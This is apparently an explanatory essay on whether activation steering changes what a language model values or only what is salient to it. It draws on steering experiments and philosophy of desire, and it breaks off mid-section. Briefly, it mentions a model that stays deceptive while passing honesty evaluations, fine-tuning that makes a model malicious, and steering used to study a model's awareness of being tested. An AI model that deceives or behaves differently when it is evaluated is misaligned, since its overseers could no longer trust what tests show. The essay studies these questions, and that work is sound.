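# Can activation steering change what an AI system values, or only what is salient to it?

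## Activation steering and two ways to read its effects

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior while it runs. An engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. The input text and the network's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same, but the output often changes a good deal. A steered language model may become affectionate, bring up weddings in an unrelated story, or make different choices in a decision task.

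It is less clear what steering changes inside the model. A steered model that starts to pick the less polluting of two products may have come to value the environment more. Or it may value everything exactly as before, with pollution more prominent in the processing that leads to the choice. A single choice isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

### How a transformer processes text

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,600 entries.

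These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer computes an update to the vector at every token position and adds it to that vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. The two main parts of a layer are attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so in "I love dogs" the vector at "dogs" can come to encode that somebody loves them. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

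To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, the model stores what attention needs from earlier positions in the KV cache. K and V stand for "keys" and "values", and a value in this sense is only a vector of stored information. Changing the residual stream at an early token alters what later layers store for that token, and the altered entries remain available after the engineer stops steering.

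A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. Unlike its weights, they differ from text to text. Most work on steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving the residual stream along that direction strengthens the concept in the model. This assumption holds often enough to be useful, but Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that pushing in a straight line works when the concept lies on a straight line in the model's representations, and some concepts may not.

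### Making a steering vector and adding it

To make an "environment" vector, an engineer collects texts about pollution and climate and a second set of texts that leave the subject out. The engineer runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer, averages the activations within each set and subtracts one average from the other. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, give this "difference-in-means" recipe in its standard form:

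v = (mean activation on environmental texts) − (mean activation on other texts)

Applying the vector takes one more line:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, a is the steering strength, and h' is what the remaining layers receive in place of h.

Suppose the residual stream had three entries instead of thousands. Two environmental texts produce the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average to (4, 1, 1). Two other texts produce (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1, 0). When the model reads a new text, its activation at the chosen layer is (2, 0, 5). With a strength of 2, the engineer adds (6, −2, 0) and gets (8, −2, 5). A later layer that responds to the first entry now receives 8 instead of 2. With a strength of −1, the result is (−1, 1, 5), which pushes the model away from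 the topic of the environment.

The third entry of the vector is zero because the two sets of texts did not differ there on average. The second entry is not zero, which shows a weakness of the method. The vector includes every average difference between the sets, whether or not the engineer intended it. Tom White found this problem in 2016 with a "smile vector" for generated images of faces. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs used to make the vector, so it also made faces less masculine. An environment vector could similarly include a moralising tone or a lack of interest in prices.

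The remaining settings are the layer, the token positions and the strength. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) search the layers from about a quarter to four fifths of the way through the network and try whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. For most methods, they discard a direction if it shifts the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues compute the vector by averaging over many pairs of contrasting examples, then add it at every position after the user's prompt. Directions can also come from dictionary learning, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to break the residual stream into a large number of interpretable directions, or "features". Anthropic then steers by adding a constant along one of them.

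Steering along even a well-chosen direction can affect more behaviours than its label suggests. Siu and colleagues steered two mid-sized open models on bias, harmful output and hallucination, then measured untargeted behaviours such as flattery of the user and judgements about everyday moral dilemmas. They found that the side effects could be severe, depending on the combination of method, model and target. A steering vector's label describes what the engineer intended, which is weak evidence of what the vector does.

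### Steering, prompting and training

A prompt also changes activations, but it does so by giving the model more text to read. Steering changes them without changing the text, and can put the residual stream into states that probably no text would produce. Training, including the further training called fine-tuning, changes the weights, so it affects every later run. A steering vector acts only while the engineer adds it, though its effects remain in the cache and in the text the model has already written.

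Simple steering has not controlled models especially well compared with these alternatives. Wu and colleagues asked two small Google models to follow instructions while working a given concept into their replies. Another model gave each reply a single grade from 0 to 2, covering the concept, relevance and fluency. Prompting averaged 0.89, three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.62 and 0.74, and difference-in-means steering scored 0.24. Yet the same difference-in-means directions were among the best at detecting concepts, ranking a text with the concept above a text without it about 94% of the time. So a direction that tracks a concept closely can still be a poor way to control behaviour. They also found that stronger steering did not help, because larger additions made the models worse at following the instruction with every steering method.

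The ranking matters less here than a limitation of the grading, which gives a reply credit for containing the concept. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in its cooking advice gets credit, but nobody would conclude from this that it values the bridge. A benchmark of this kind measures whether steering took effect, and it would give a change in values much the same score as a change in topic.

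### The 2023 experiments and a disputed name

The simple version of the technique dates from 2023, when Alexander Turner and colleagues applied it to GPT-2-XL. Earlier researchers had steered language models with vectors found by numerical optimisation. Instead of optimising a vector, Turner's team took the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts. In one demonstration, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the result by five and added it before the sixth layer. Their paper, *Activation Addition* (2023), reports that the model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

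The most thoroughly tested vector was about weddings. The team made it by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word "wedding" or "weddings". At the best layer, over 90% of the steered completions discussed weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. On the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", "wedding" became the most likely next word. Steering hardly affected the model's grasp of other subjects, and the model did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

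The team tested whether the vector worked like an extra word in the prompt and found that its effect was more selective. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering cut perplexity on sentences about weddings to 87.5% of its normal level and left it at 99.4% on unrelated sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence had a similar effect on the wedding sentences (89%) but raised perplexity on the unrelated ones to 113%. A random vector as large as the team's "anger" vector barely changed what the model wrote, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain steering's effects.

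The team also tried to install a rule that the model should say a particular silly phrase after the word "goose", but got gibberish. They could make the model mention a vector's topic but could not give it a conditional instruction. This fits the view that the vector makes a topic more salient and does little else, though GPT-2-XL was a weak model and may have lacked any mechanism for following such a rule.

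The team first called the method "algebraic value editing". The name came from work on a small network that moved a mouse through mazes towards cheese, in which Turner wrote of "motivational vectors" and of modifying the network's "runtime goals". When the GPT-2-XL results appeared, a reader objected that it was pretentious to talk about editing a model's values when nobody knew what values were. The team replied that it had phased out the name for that reason. The replacement, "activation addition", describes the operation without implying what it achieves.

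The conjecture behind the old name was that simple additions of this kind could deeply modify "alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. Looking back in 2024, Turner judged that it seemed true, but the wording is loose enough to cover either a change of values or a change of topic. In 2023 he had been more guarded. He said the method might offer anything from "superficial stylistic edits" to a quick way to switch a model's priorities on and off, and that he did not know which.

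Steering has moved from older models such as GPT-2-XL into the work of leading AI companies. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, discusses how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along features connected with evaluations before its release in 2025, to study the model's awareness of being tested. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded that in June 2026 Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods it might use, without users seeing the intervention, to make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people trying to build rival frontier models. Within two days, the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described those measures as an initial version. Research on the basics also continues. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents an evaluation suite for steering methods, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) addresses how to reduce the search for good settings. Both appeared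 in autumn 2026.

### The purchasing assistant

Imagine a language model that buys supplies for an office. It needs a case of printer paper, which two suppliers offer. Supplier A charges $100 for paper that accounts for 10 kg of carbon dioxide, and Supplier B charges $120 for the same product, but theirs accounts for 4 kg. The model sees all four figures and picks A. An engineer then adds an environment vector to the model's activations, changes nothing else, and runs it again. This time the model picks B.

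On one reading, the assistant now values lower emissions more as an end, enough to pay an extra $20 in this case, and it should give them more weight in other purchases too. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to want or value something, but on most views it involves more than a single choice.

The other reading is that only salience has changed. The emissions figures stand out and draw processing to themselves, somewhat as a shopper who has just walked past a poster of a flooded town may notice the green label on a packet. A kilogram of carbon dioxide is worth no more to the assistant than it was before. It simply takes up more of the processing that settles the order, and the price takes up less. (A changed belief about the suppliers could also produce the switch, as could a change in the character that the model is playing.)

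The difference matters when people use steering to make a system safer, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only wants this one order to go to supplier B. Suppose a company steers its assistant towards honesty. If the steering has changed what the assistant values, there is some reason to expect it to be honest in untested situations, including ones where lying would be advantageous and nothing in the text brings honesty to mind. If the steering has only made honesty salient, the assistant may often talk about honesty and choose the option with "honest" in its description, yet still deceive someone through a step that isn't described in those terms. Both assistants could pass an evaluation made up of questions about honesty.

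The size of the gap is an empirical question, and the two readings predict different behavior when the choice is harder than picking A or B. Four tests check whether the assistant gives up money for cleaner air at a consistent rate, whether its preference carries over to new situations and lasts after the steering stops, whether the preference holds up against text that pushes the other way, and whether the assistant finds another way to lower emissions when the obvious one is blocked.

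## What it is to want or value something

To tell whether steering has changed what the purchasing assistant wants, we need some idea of what wanting is. Someone who wants a cup of tea tends to make one, enjoy the thought of it, think it a good idea and keep thinking about it. Philosophers agree on this but disagree about which of these tendencies makes the state a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts the main theories by the tendency their defenders treat as essential. Steering might produce some of these tendencies without the others, so whether it changes a desire can depend on the theory.

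### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest form, to desire a state of affairs, such as the office's purchases causing less pollution, is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Someone can be disposed to act without acting. A woman may want a mango, for example, but not try to get one because the shop is far away and she is tired.

On this theory, the environment vector changed a desire, since the assistant now acts in a way that leads to less pollution. But the theory counts too many things as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, so the theory implies that she wants to stutter. It also implies that GPT-2-XL wanted to discuss weddings once Turner's team had added the wedding vector. Any vector with a reliable effect on the output would count as changing a desire, so the theory can't distinguish a change of values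 from a change of topic.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Michael Smith defended a version that adds belief, on which to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring p about. The woman with the stutter no longer counts as wanting to stutter, because she doesn't, for instance, seek out situations that she expects to make her stutter worse.

Steering changes a desire in Smith's sense only if it changes how the assistant acts on its beliefs. Suppose the assistant learns that the catalogue swapped the two emissions figures, so the cheap Supplier A is also the cleaner one. If the assistant wants lower emissions, it should now buy from A. If the vector only made it more likely to choose Supplier B, or products whose descriptions mention the climate, the assistant may well stay with B. A desire for lower emissions should also lead it to use other means, such as combining two deliveries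 into one, whenever the assistant believes that they would cut emissions.

### The player who double-faults

A case that Dennis Stampe described in 1986 is a problem even for this version. A tennis player believes that serving in a particular way will make him double-fault, which means missing both permitted serves and losing the point. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves in exactly that way, and he double-faults. So he is disposed to do something that he believes will bring about a double fault, and he does it because he believes this. Yet he doesn't want to double-fault, and in fact strongly wants not to.

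A defender of Smith's theory can point to the word "whatever". The nervous player is disposed towards one kind of serve, while a player who wanted to lose the point, perhaps because of a bribe, would also be willing to step over the line or hit the ball into the crowd. This reply helps, but a sufficiently nervous player might make several of the errors he thinks of. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau propose instead that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the actions that satisfy it. On their view, the nervous player's belief isn't a desire to double-fault, because causing double faults isn't its function, even though it causes one.

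In Stampe's case, a tennis player's thought produces the act it is about, though he doesn't favour the act. The environment vector could work the same way, by making pollution prominent in the assistant's processing so that the model writes "Supplier B", the answer that usually goes with talk of pollution. The tennis player's dismay shows that he didn't want the result. But the assistant may have no contrary wish for the vector to override, so its behaviour need not look like a mistake.

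A thought of double-faulting and a desire to double-fault have the same content. They differ in attitude, which is the way someone holds that content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this distinction to AI. When researchers find that a system represents something, the representation could be a goal, a belief, a probability or a mere supposition. An engineer who builds an environment vector from texts about pollution has picked out a content, but this method doesn't establish which attitude the system takes toward it.

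Millikan's and Papineau's repair suggests that the answer depends on which mechanism the vector acts on. Training may have shaped some mechanism in the network to move choices towards cleaner outcomes. If the vector acts on that mechanism, the result is at least a candidate for a changed desire, but not if the vector acts only on mechanisms that training shaped to predict which words follow talk of pollution.

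### Pleasure, goodness and learning

Some philosophers define desire by feeling rather than, as Smith does, by action. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in p seeming true and displeasure in p seeming false. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, instead defines desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines that p. Galen Strawson defends a theory of this kind partly by describing creatures that can feel but have never been able to act, and that still seem to want what would please them. The usual objection is that people feel pleased because they got what they wanted, so pleasure is an effect of desire, not desire itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, add that an agent could want to do its duty and get no pleasure from doing it.

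On this theory, steering would have to change what the assistant is disposed to enjoy in order to change its desires. Neither a purchase nor a paragraph in which the assistant writes warmly about clean air could show such a change. If AI systems have no conscious feelings, the theory implies that they probably have no desires for steering to change.

An older view, perhaps that of Socrates, is that to want something is to think it good. Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds supports this view. The man doesn't enjoy doing it, doesn't want to listen to anything, and sees no good in it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, report Quinn's intuition that the man does not desire to turn on radios, even though he reliably does so.

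Philosophers differ on what "thinking it good" amounts to. Gregory (2017) argues in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that to desire to do something is to believe there is a reason to do it, meaning a consideration in its favour. This explains why evidence can change desires, as when someone stops wanting to vote for a party after hearing that its policies won't work. Stampe and Graham Oddie instead compare desire to perception. On their view, a thing has to appear good to the person who desires it, and it may not appear good even to someone who believes it is.

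Animals are a problem for all these views. Rats want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good. David Lewis raised a more technical objection to the version that identifies desires with beliefs. In standard decision theory, new evidence changes an agent's beliefs and its motivations in different ways, so the strength of a desire can't always match the degree of belief that something is good.

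On a good-based theory, steering changes what the assistant values only if it changes how good lower emissions seem to the assistant, not just how often emissions figure in its processing. The assistant doesn't need a concept of goodness for this. An evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how good an item is to the system, might be enough. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a search for such states in one of Google's models, where steering had a weak effect on the model's choices. Gregory's version also predicts that a real desire will respond to evidence. If the assistant learns that Supplier B made up its emissions figures, its interest in B should fade. If it keeps buying from B anyway, it looks more like the man with the radios.

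Timothy Schroeder bases his theory of desire on neuroscience. The brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, contributes to action, to pleasure and to some aspects of attention. It also drives a form of unconscious learning from reward. On Schroeder's theory, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive this learning. The theory awkwardly implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it never enjoyed them, missed them when it rained or did anything to get them. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, also objects that the theory does not sharply distinguish desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, even though the two influence action differently in experiments on incentive learning.

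On Schroeder's theory, there is almost no way for steering to change a desire. The engineer adds the vector while the weights are fixed, so there is no reward-based learning for it to redirect. The nearest equivalent is learning within a single conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models adapt to examples and corrections in their input. One could check whether the steered assistant treats a low-emission order as a success and repeats whatever led to it, but that would be reward-based learning at most in a loose sense.

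Many philosophers hold holistic theories, on which to desire something is to have enough of the usual dispositions to pursue it, enjoy it, judge it good and notice information relevant to it. T. M. Scanlon gives attention a more central place, which brings wanting close to salience. Functionalists such as Lewis require an internal state that plays enough of these causal roles. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, a creature has a desire if its behaviour as a whole makes sense as that of something with the desire. Either way, steering would have to change many of these dispositions, and a single purchase with some extra attention to pollution shows a change in only a few.

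### Having a desire and acting on it

A person can have a desire without thinking about it or acting on it. Someone may want new skates for months but think about them only now and then. Philosophers call a desire standing when it is idle and occurrent when it plays some part in the person's thoughts or behaviour. Seeing skates in a shop window can make the standing desire occurrent without creating a new desire.

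Steering might do the same to the assistant. Its training may have left it with some preference for less pollution that was inactive, or too ineffective to outweigh $20, when it first chose A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle about parents. A sleepy parent is less disposed to do things for a child than the same parent wide awake, but it would be strange to conclude that the parent wants the child's welfare less. Sleepiness only makes the desire less able to influence action. If the environment vector works as coffee would on the sleepy parent, it changes the assistant's choices without changing the strength of its desires. This is close to the salience reading, except that here the assistant has a desire for the steering to work on.

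Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations are in its weights and its occurrent ones are in its activations. If desires followed the same pattern, steering could not change a standing desire, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The line between fine-tuning and steering is not firm. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that fine-tuning can amount to teaching the network to add a constant vector to its residual stream. If an engineer would have added the same vector by hand, the fine-tuned and steered models carry out equivalent computations. It would then be odd to credit one with a new standing desire and the other with a passing impulse. To tell a desire from an impulse, it is better to ask how the running system is disposed to behave, over what range of situations and for how long, than where the vector is stored.

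Agents also want many things only as means to something else. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake, which is an intrinsic desire, and also because he would lose sleep if she didn't, which makes it partly instrumental. The steered assistant could pick B because the vector has led it to expect that its employer would like a greener office. Its choices would then change without any change in its values, because it would still be trying to please its employer.

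### Wanting and valuing

A person can desire something, even intrinsically, without valuing it. Gary Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, but doesn't think there is anything to be said for doing it. Watson distinguishes what moves a person to act from what the person uses to judge what is best to do, all things considered. In most people these largely coincide. Addiction is the standard exception, and Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses a woman who desperately wants another hit of heroin and wishes that she didn't. He reports that many people have the intuition that the craving isn't part of her true self.

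In his essay "Valuing", Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is to believe that it is valuable, be open to a range of emotions about it, regard those emotions as appropriate, and treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. The belief alone isn't enough, since many people believe that folk dancing is valuable but don't value it themselves.

Scheffler's conditions about emotion are hard to apply to a language model, but his condition about reasons and Watson's comparison between what an agent does and what it judges best both apply fairly well. Suppose the steered assistant buys from B, although its comparison of the suppliers on price, quality and emissions still favours A. The vector has then produced something like a craving. If the comparison now favours B, and the assistant also counts emissions when comparing options for very different purchases, this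 is more like valuing. But a written comparison alone is weak evidence, because the vector can change the wording of the comparison as easily as it changes the purchase.

### Values as many separate influences

Most of these theories treat a value as a single thing that an agent has or lacks. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner, the researcher behind the 2023 steering experiments, proposed an alternative called shard theory. A shard is a set of computations that past reinforcement has built up and that particular situations activate. In their example, a baby tastes juice, and the reward strengthens whatever the baby's brain was computing just before. When the baby next sees a pouch of juice, similar computations run and push the baby towards grabbing it. With more experience, the shard can also influence plans, such as going to the room where the juice is. An adult has many shards.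 Different situations activate different ones, and the active ones compete to influence what the person does.

Values in this sense inherently depend on context. Someone's honesty may be strong at work and weak at the card table, with no single underlying setting that explains both. This view also explains how steering could have large effects with so little effort. Training has already built a shard that favours less pollution, and the vector activates it when the ordinary paper order doesn't, so the engineer has activated an existing value rather than installed a new one.

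Beckmann and Butlin reason similarly about personas, the characters that a language model can play. Developers have found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, such as medicine and politics. Training on code can't plausibly have created all of this behaviour, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that it was already available in the weights and that the fine-tuning made it accessible. Their evidence is about whole characters, so it doesn't show that a model has a separate shard for each value. But when a simple vector has broad and organised effects, their evidence does make it more natural to think that the vector activates something already in the model than that it installs something new.

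If steering works by activating shards, it should be able to bring out a concern that training has left in the network, along with whatever the model has learned about how to act on it, but not create a concern that training never put there. Activating a shard also differs from making a topic salient, because an active shard pushes the model towards certain outcomes, while a salient topic may only make certain words more likely.

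The problem with shard theory is that almost any reliable effect can be described as the activation of a shard. For example, one could say that GPT-2-XL had a shard for weddings. Unless a shard must favour outcomes and not only words, the theory faces the same problem that stuttering poses for the simple action-based theory.

### Whether a language model can want anything

All this assumes that the assistant has desires of some kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that existing systems have desires on nearly every theory that doesn't require consciousness. They focus on language agents, which are language models with added software for memory, observation and planning. In their main example, a simulated town called Smallville, one agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the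 plans. These conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. A purchasing assistant that can search catalogues, place orders and keep records is roughly this type of system.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about the language model on its own. They find good evidence that models have internal representations of the world, but much less evidence that they have stable dispositions to act. The most serious objection, they think, is that a slight change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or the outputs might vary while a deeper goal, such as pleasing the user, stays the same.

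If rewording the catalogue makes the assistant switch suppliers as easily as the steering vector does, the assistant had no settled preference about emissions for the vector to change.

Patrick Butlin has done the most to say what might be missing. The PhilPeople summary of his chapter "Desire in AI" gives one reason to think AI systems could have desires, which is that developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, and similar forms of learning are associated with desire in humans and animals. Elsewhere he argues that having a goal isn't enough for desire. Sorbonne Université's course slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lay out the argument. Butlin accepts that the Smallville agents are agents and that they represent their goals. But the man with the radios also has a state that combines with his beliefs to produce action, and that state doesn't seem to be a desire.

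Butlin therefore adds two conditions. The system has to use the goal in practical reasoning, where actions count as better or worse by how well they serve the goal. And it has to acquire and revise its goals through processes that tend to make them fit together, for example when frustration leads it to drop a goal that clashes with the others. The Smallville agents fail the second condition because their designers fix their goals.

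A steering vector seems to fail Butlin's condition even more clearly, because the engineer adds it from outside and nothing has brought it into line with the assistant's other ends. But if shard theory is roughly right, the vector only triggers a concern that developed in training alongside everything else the model learned. It is also debatable whether the condition is necessary for desire or only typical of human desire. People who suddenly acquire a desire through illness or medication do seem to want the thing, at least while the desire lasts.

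Murray Shanahan is a more thorough sceptic. He sees a simple chatbot as playing the part of someone with beliefs and desires, and warns against taking talk of its beliefs and desires too literally. His reasons concern what the systems can do, so they weaken as the systems improve. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between role play and authentic desire. *Desire homuncularism* draws on a more demanding idea from Terrence Deacon, that genuine purposes arise only in systems whose parts work to keep the system going, as a living thing's parts do. More memory would not give a language model purposes in that sense.

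If the strictest sceptics are right, models value nothing, so steering never changes what they value. An assistant that pursues lower emissions by whatever means it finds would still differ in practice from one that only favours sentences about lower emissions.

### The model or the character

We also need to ask whether a desire belongs to the model or to an author it is imitating. Andreas (2022) pointed out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model learns from text by many people with different beliefs and desires. A prompt narrows down who the author might be, and the model continues the text as an author with particular beliefs and desires would, without being committed to them itself.

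Beckmann and Butlin think three candidates deserve to be taken seriously. The first is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. The second is the part of such a conversation in which one persona is active. The third is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. They use "persona" to mean a stable and recognisable profile of behaviour with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant.

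Suppose the environment vector turns the helpful assistant into a committed activist. If desires belong to the virtual instance, its desires have changed. If they belong to a persona, the assistant's own values are unchanged, and a character with other values has replaced it. Beckmann and Butlin compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who had known him said he was "no longer Gage", but almost everyone counts him as one man who changed. He kept his memories, and a model that changes persona in mid-conversation likewise keeps access to the earlier KV cache. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as a real problem for the view that a new persona is a new mind. For the purchasing assistant, it makes sense to attribute values to the whole running system, including its records and tools, and to treat a change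 of character as one possible explanation of why those values seem different.

### A working definition of a changed value

These theories won't all agree on one definition, but most of their defenders could accept something like this:

> Steering changes what a system values when it changes how much weight the system gives to an outcome for its own sake. The new weight has to affect the system's choice of any action it believes will bring about the outcome, and how it trades that outcome off against its other goals. The weight also has to persist across situations, including ones that contain no reminder of the outcome.

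The definition's reference to belief comes from Smith, and it excludes the stutter. The tennis player does not meet the definition because he would give up nothing for a double fault. The man with the radios may meet it if he is willing to pay for new batteries, but those who think that desire requires seeing some good in its object will also want to look for an evaluative representation inside the system. The definition includes many of the features that holistic theorists associate with desire. Schroeder and the defenders of pleasure-based theories would still object, since it requires neither learning nor feeling.

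Under this definition, activating an old value can count as a change, because the test is how much weight the outcome has while the steering is on, whether or not the engineer created the concern behind it. Someone could object that steering might make a desire more effective without making it stronger, as coffee does for the parent. But coffee makes the parent more effective at everything, so the child's welfare keeps its weight relative to other things. The objection has little force if a vector raises the influence of one concern alone, against every competing good and in every situation. It is much more convincing if the extra influence appears only when the text includes emissions figures.

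## How salience and association move choice

People often choose differently without wanting anything new. A woman who walks past a bakery buys a bun she wouldn't have missed if she had taken another street, and a driver slows down for a few miles after passing an accident. Salience explains such choices by what is most prominent in the person's mind, and association explains them by how one thought leads to another. Either could explain the purchasing assistant's switch to Supplier B.

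### What salience is

Something is salient to a person when it stands out from the other things she could notice or think about. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, distinguishes several uses of the word. Some philosophers mean the experience of a thing standing out, while others mean its role in thinking, such as how quickly and easily someone retrieves it. People also call a child's needs salient even when the parent ignores them, meaning that the parent ought to notice them. The definition about thinking is the most useful for language models, because researchers can study what influences a model's processing without first settling whether it has experiences.

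Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, describes attention as something a person is always doing, namely ranking the states of her own mind by priority. At a concert, she may give hearing the drums priority over hearing the guitar solo, and give both priority over seeing the audience. Her decisions partly control this ranking. Salience also affects it, and Watzl defines the salience of a mental state as roughly the degree to which it commands priority, whatever the person decides. A phone that beeps during the solo moves up the ranking against her will. (The attention mechanism in a transformer is something else. It may contribute to what stands out for a model, but so may anything that makes a representation easier for later layers to use.)

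Salience can change while a person's information stays the same, so it is different from belief. *Salience Perspectives* gives the example of two newspaper articles that report the same facts but put different ones in the headline. Whiteley (2024) argues that even the order in which a writer mentions things creates a pattern of salience. Steering could likewise rank the emissions higher while leaving the assistant with the same four figures and the same beliefs about them.

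Salience is also not the same as value. In *Salience and what matters*, Archer discusses Watzl's example of a fire alarm that captures your attention even though you know it is only a test. Archer adds the example of a parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder who can't follow a child's stories about school because thoughts of the parent's own unwashed hands keep intruding. The parent understands that the child matters and the unwashed hands don't. Conversely, your partner may matter more to you than anyone else in the room, but an acquaintance who is talking stands out more.

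These episodes are brief or unusual, but Jessie Munton's work on prejudice suggests that salience can also have lasting effects. In *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, Munton argues that some forms of prejudice consist entirely in certain information being easier to reach than other information, with no hostile belief or feeling behind them. Watzl describes an employer who dwells on the weak parts of one group's CVs and the strong parts of another's. An employer with this habit would make the same kind of choice for years, and from outside it would look like a preference. So a broad and lasting effect on choices isn't enough to show that a steering vector changed what the model values.

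### Vividness and the strength of a desire

If salience isn't value, it must affect choice in some other way. Neil Sinhababu, who develops ideas from David Hume, thinks it makes existing desires more effective. Desires move us to act, make some prospects pleasant and direct our attention. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), Sinhababu proposes that all these effects grow when a person sees or imagines the object of the desire more vividly, which he calls "Amplification by Vividness". In his own example, he wasted time on Facebook when he should have been writing, because his friends' posts were in front of him and the benefits of finishing the article were distant and abstract.

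*The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu, 2009) retells Hume's example from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians let only Aristides hear it, and he told them that it would benefit Athens greatly but was very unjust. They voted against it unanimously. Hume disagreed with a historian who took this as proof of their love of justice, because the Athenians had heard only the general word "advantage", which is hard to picture. If someone had described burning fleets and undefended coasts, the same desires might have led them to vote for the plan.

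Whether the desires stay the same is open to dispute. Miyazono (2018), in *Vivid Representations and Their Effects*, points out that many philosophers define the strength of a desire by its effects. On that definition, vividness can't increase a desire's effects without also increasing its strength. Sinhababu had compared his desire to write with Usain Bolt's speed, since Bolt is faster than a walking philosopher even while asleep. Miyazono finds this unconvincing because desires do seem to weaken temporarily, as when someone who loves beer may not want another after three or four pints.

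Sinhababu's *Reply to Symposiasts* separates two measures of a desire's strength. The baseline is how strong the desire is when nothing makes its object vivid. The final strength adds the temporary amplification from vividness, and it predicts what the person will do. Sinhababu uses only the baseline to judge what it is rational for the person to do, since having Facebook open doesn't make it wiser to waste the evening on it. Sinhababu concedes that vividness strengthens a desire in one sense, but the distinction still matters for steering, because an environment vector might raise the baseline or only the amplification.

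Sinhababu's account also suggests some ways to tell whether a vector only amplifies an existing concern. In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (2016), he compares a hungry person and a full person looking at strawberries. Seeing them more vividly strongly affects the hungry person but makes little difference to the full one. Similarly, a vector that only amplifies should do little to a model that has no concern about pollution. An engineer could check for such a concern by offering a model two suppliers with the same price and different emissions. If the model picks between them at random without steering but reliably picks the cleaner one with it, the vector has done more than amplify an existing concern.

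Miyazono also points out that many people who waste time on Facebook want to avoid it. Seeing Facebook vividly should strengthen that desire too, so Sinhababu needs to explain why the temptation usually wins. The same reasoning suggests another test for steering. If a vector only makes the environment more vivid, it should amplify attitudes against environmentalism as well as attitudes in favour. Suppose a prompt has the assistant play a buyer who resents paying for anything labelled green. Greater vividness should make this buyer avoid Supplier B more firmly, while greater concern for clean air should move the buyer towards B.

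Sinhababu doesn't define vividness precisely. Miyazono suggests that it may be related to what the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call incentive salience, in which the brain marks a stimulus as attractive and worth working for. Incentive salience is already a large part of wanting, whereas "salience" in this report means only standing out.

### Salience in economics

Economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed a theory that quantifies salience, in papers on risky choices in 2012 and on shopping in 2013. They start with the example of a shopper who thinks a French wine is 50% better than an Australian one. In a shop, the French wine costs $20 and the Australian wine costs $10, so she buys the Australian. At a restaurant, each bottle costs $40 more, and she orders the French wine for $60 rather than the Australian for $50. Her opinion of the wines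 and the $10 price difference are the same in both places, but $10 stands out less at restaurant prices.

In their theory, an attribute stands out when it is far from the average among the available options, relative to its size. One formula they use is

salience = |value − average| / (value + average)

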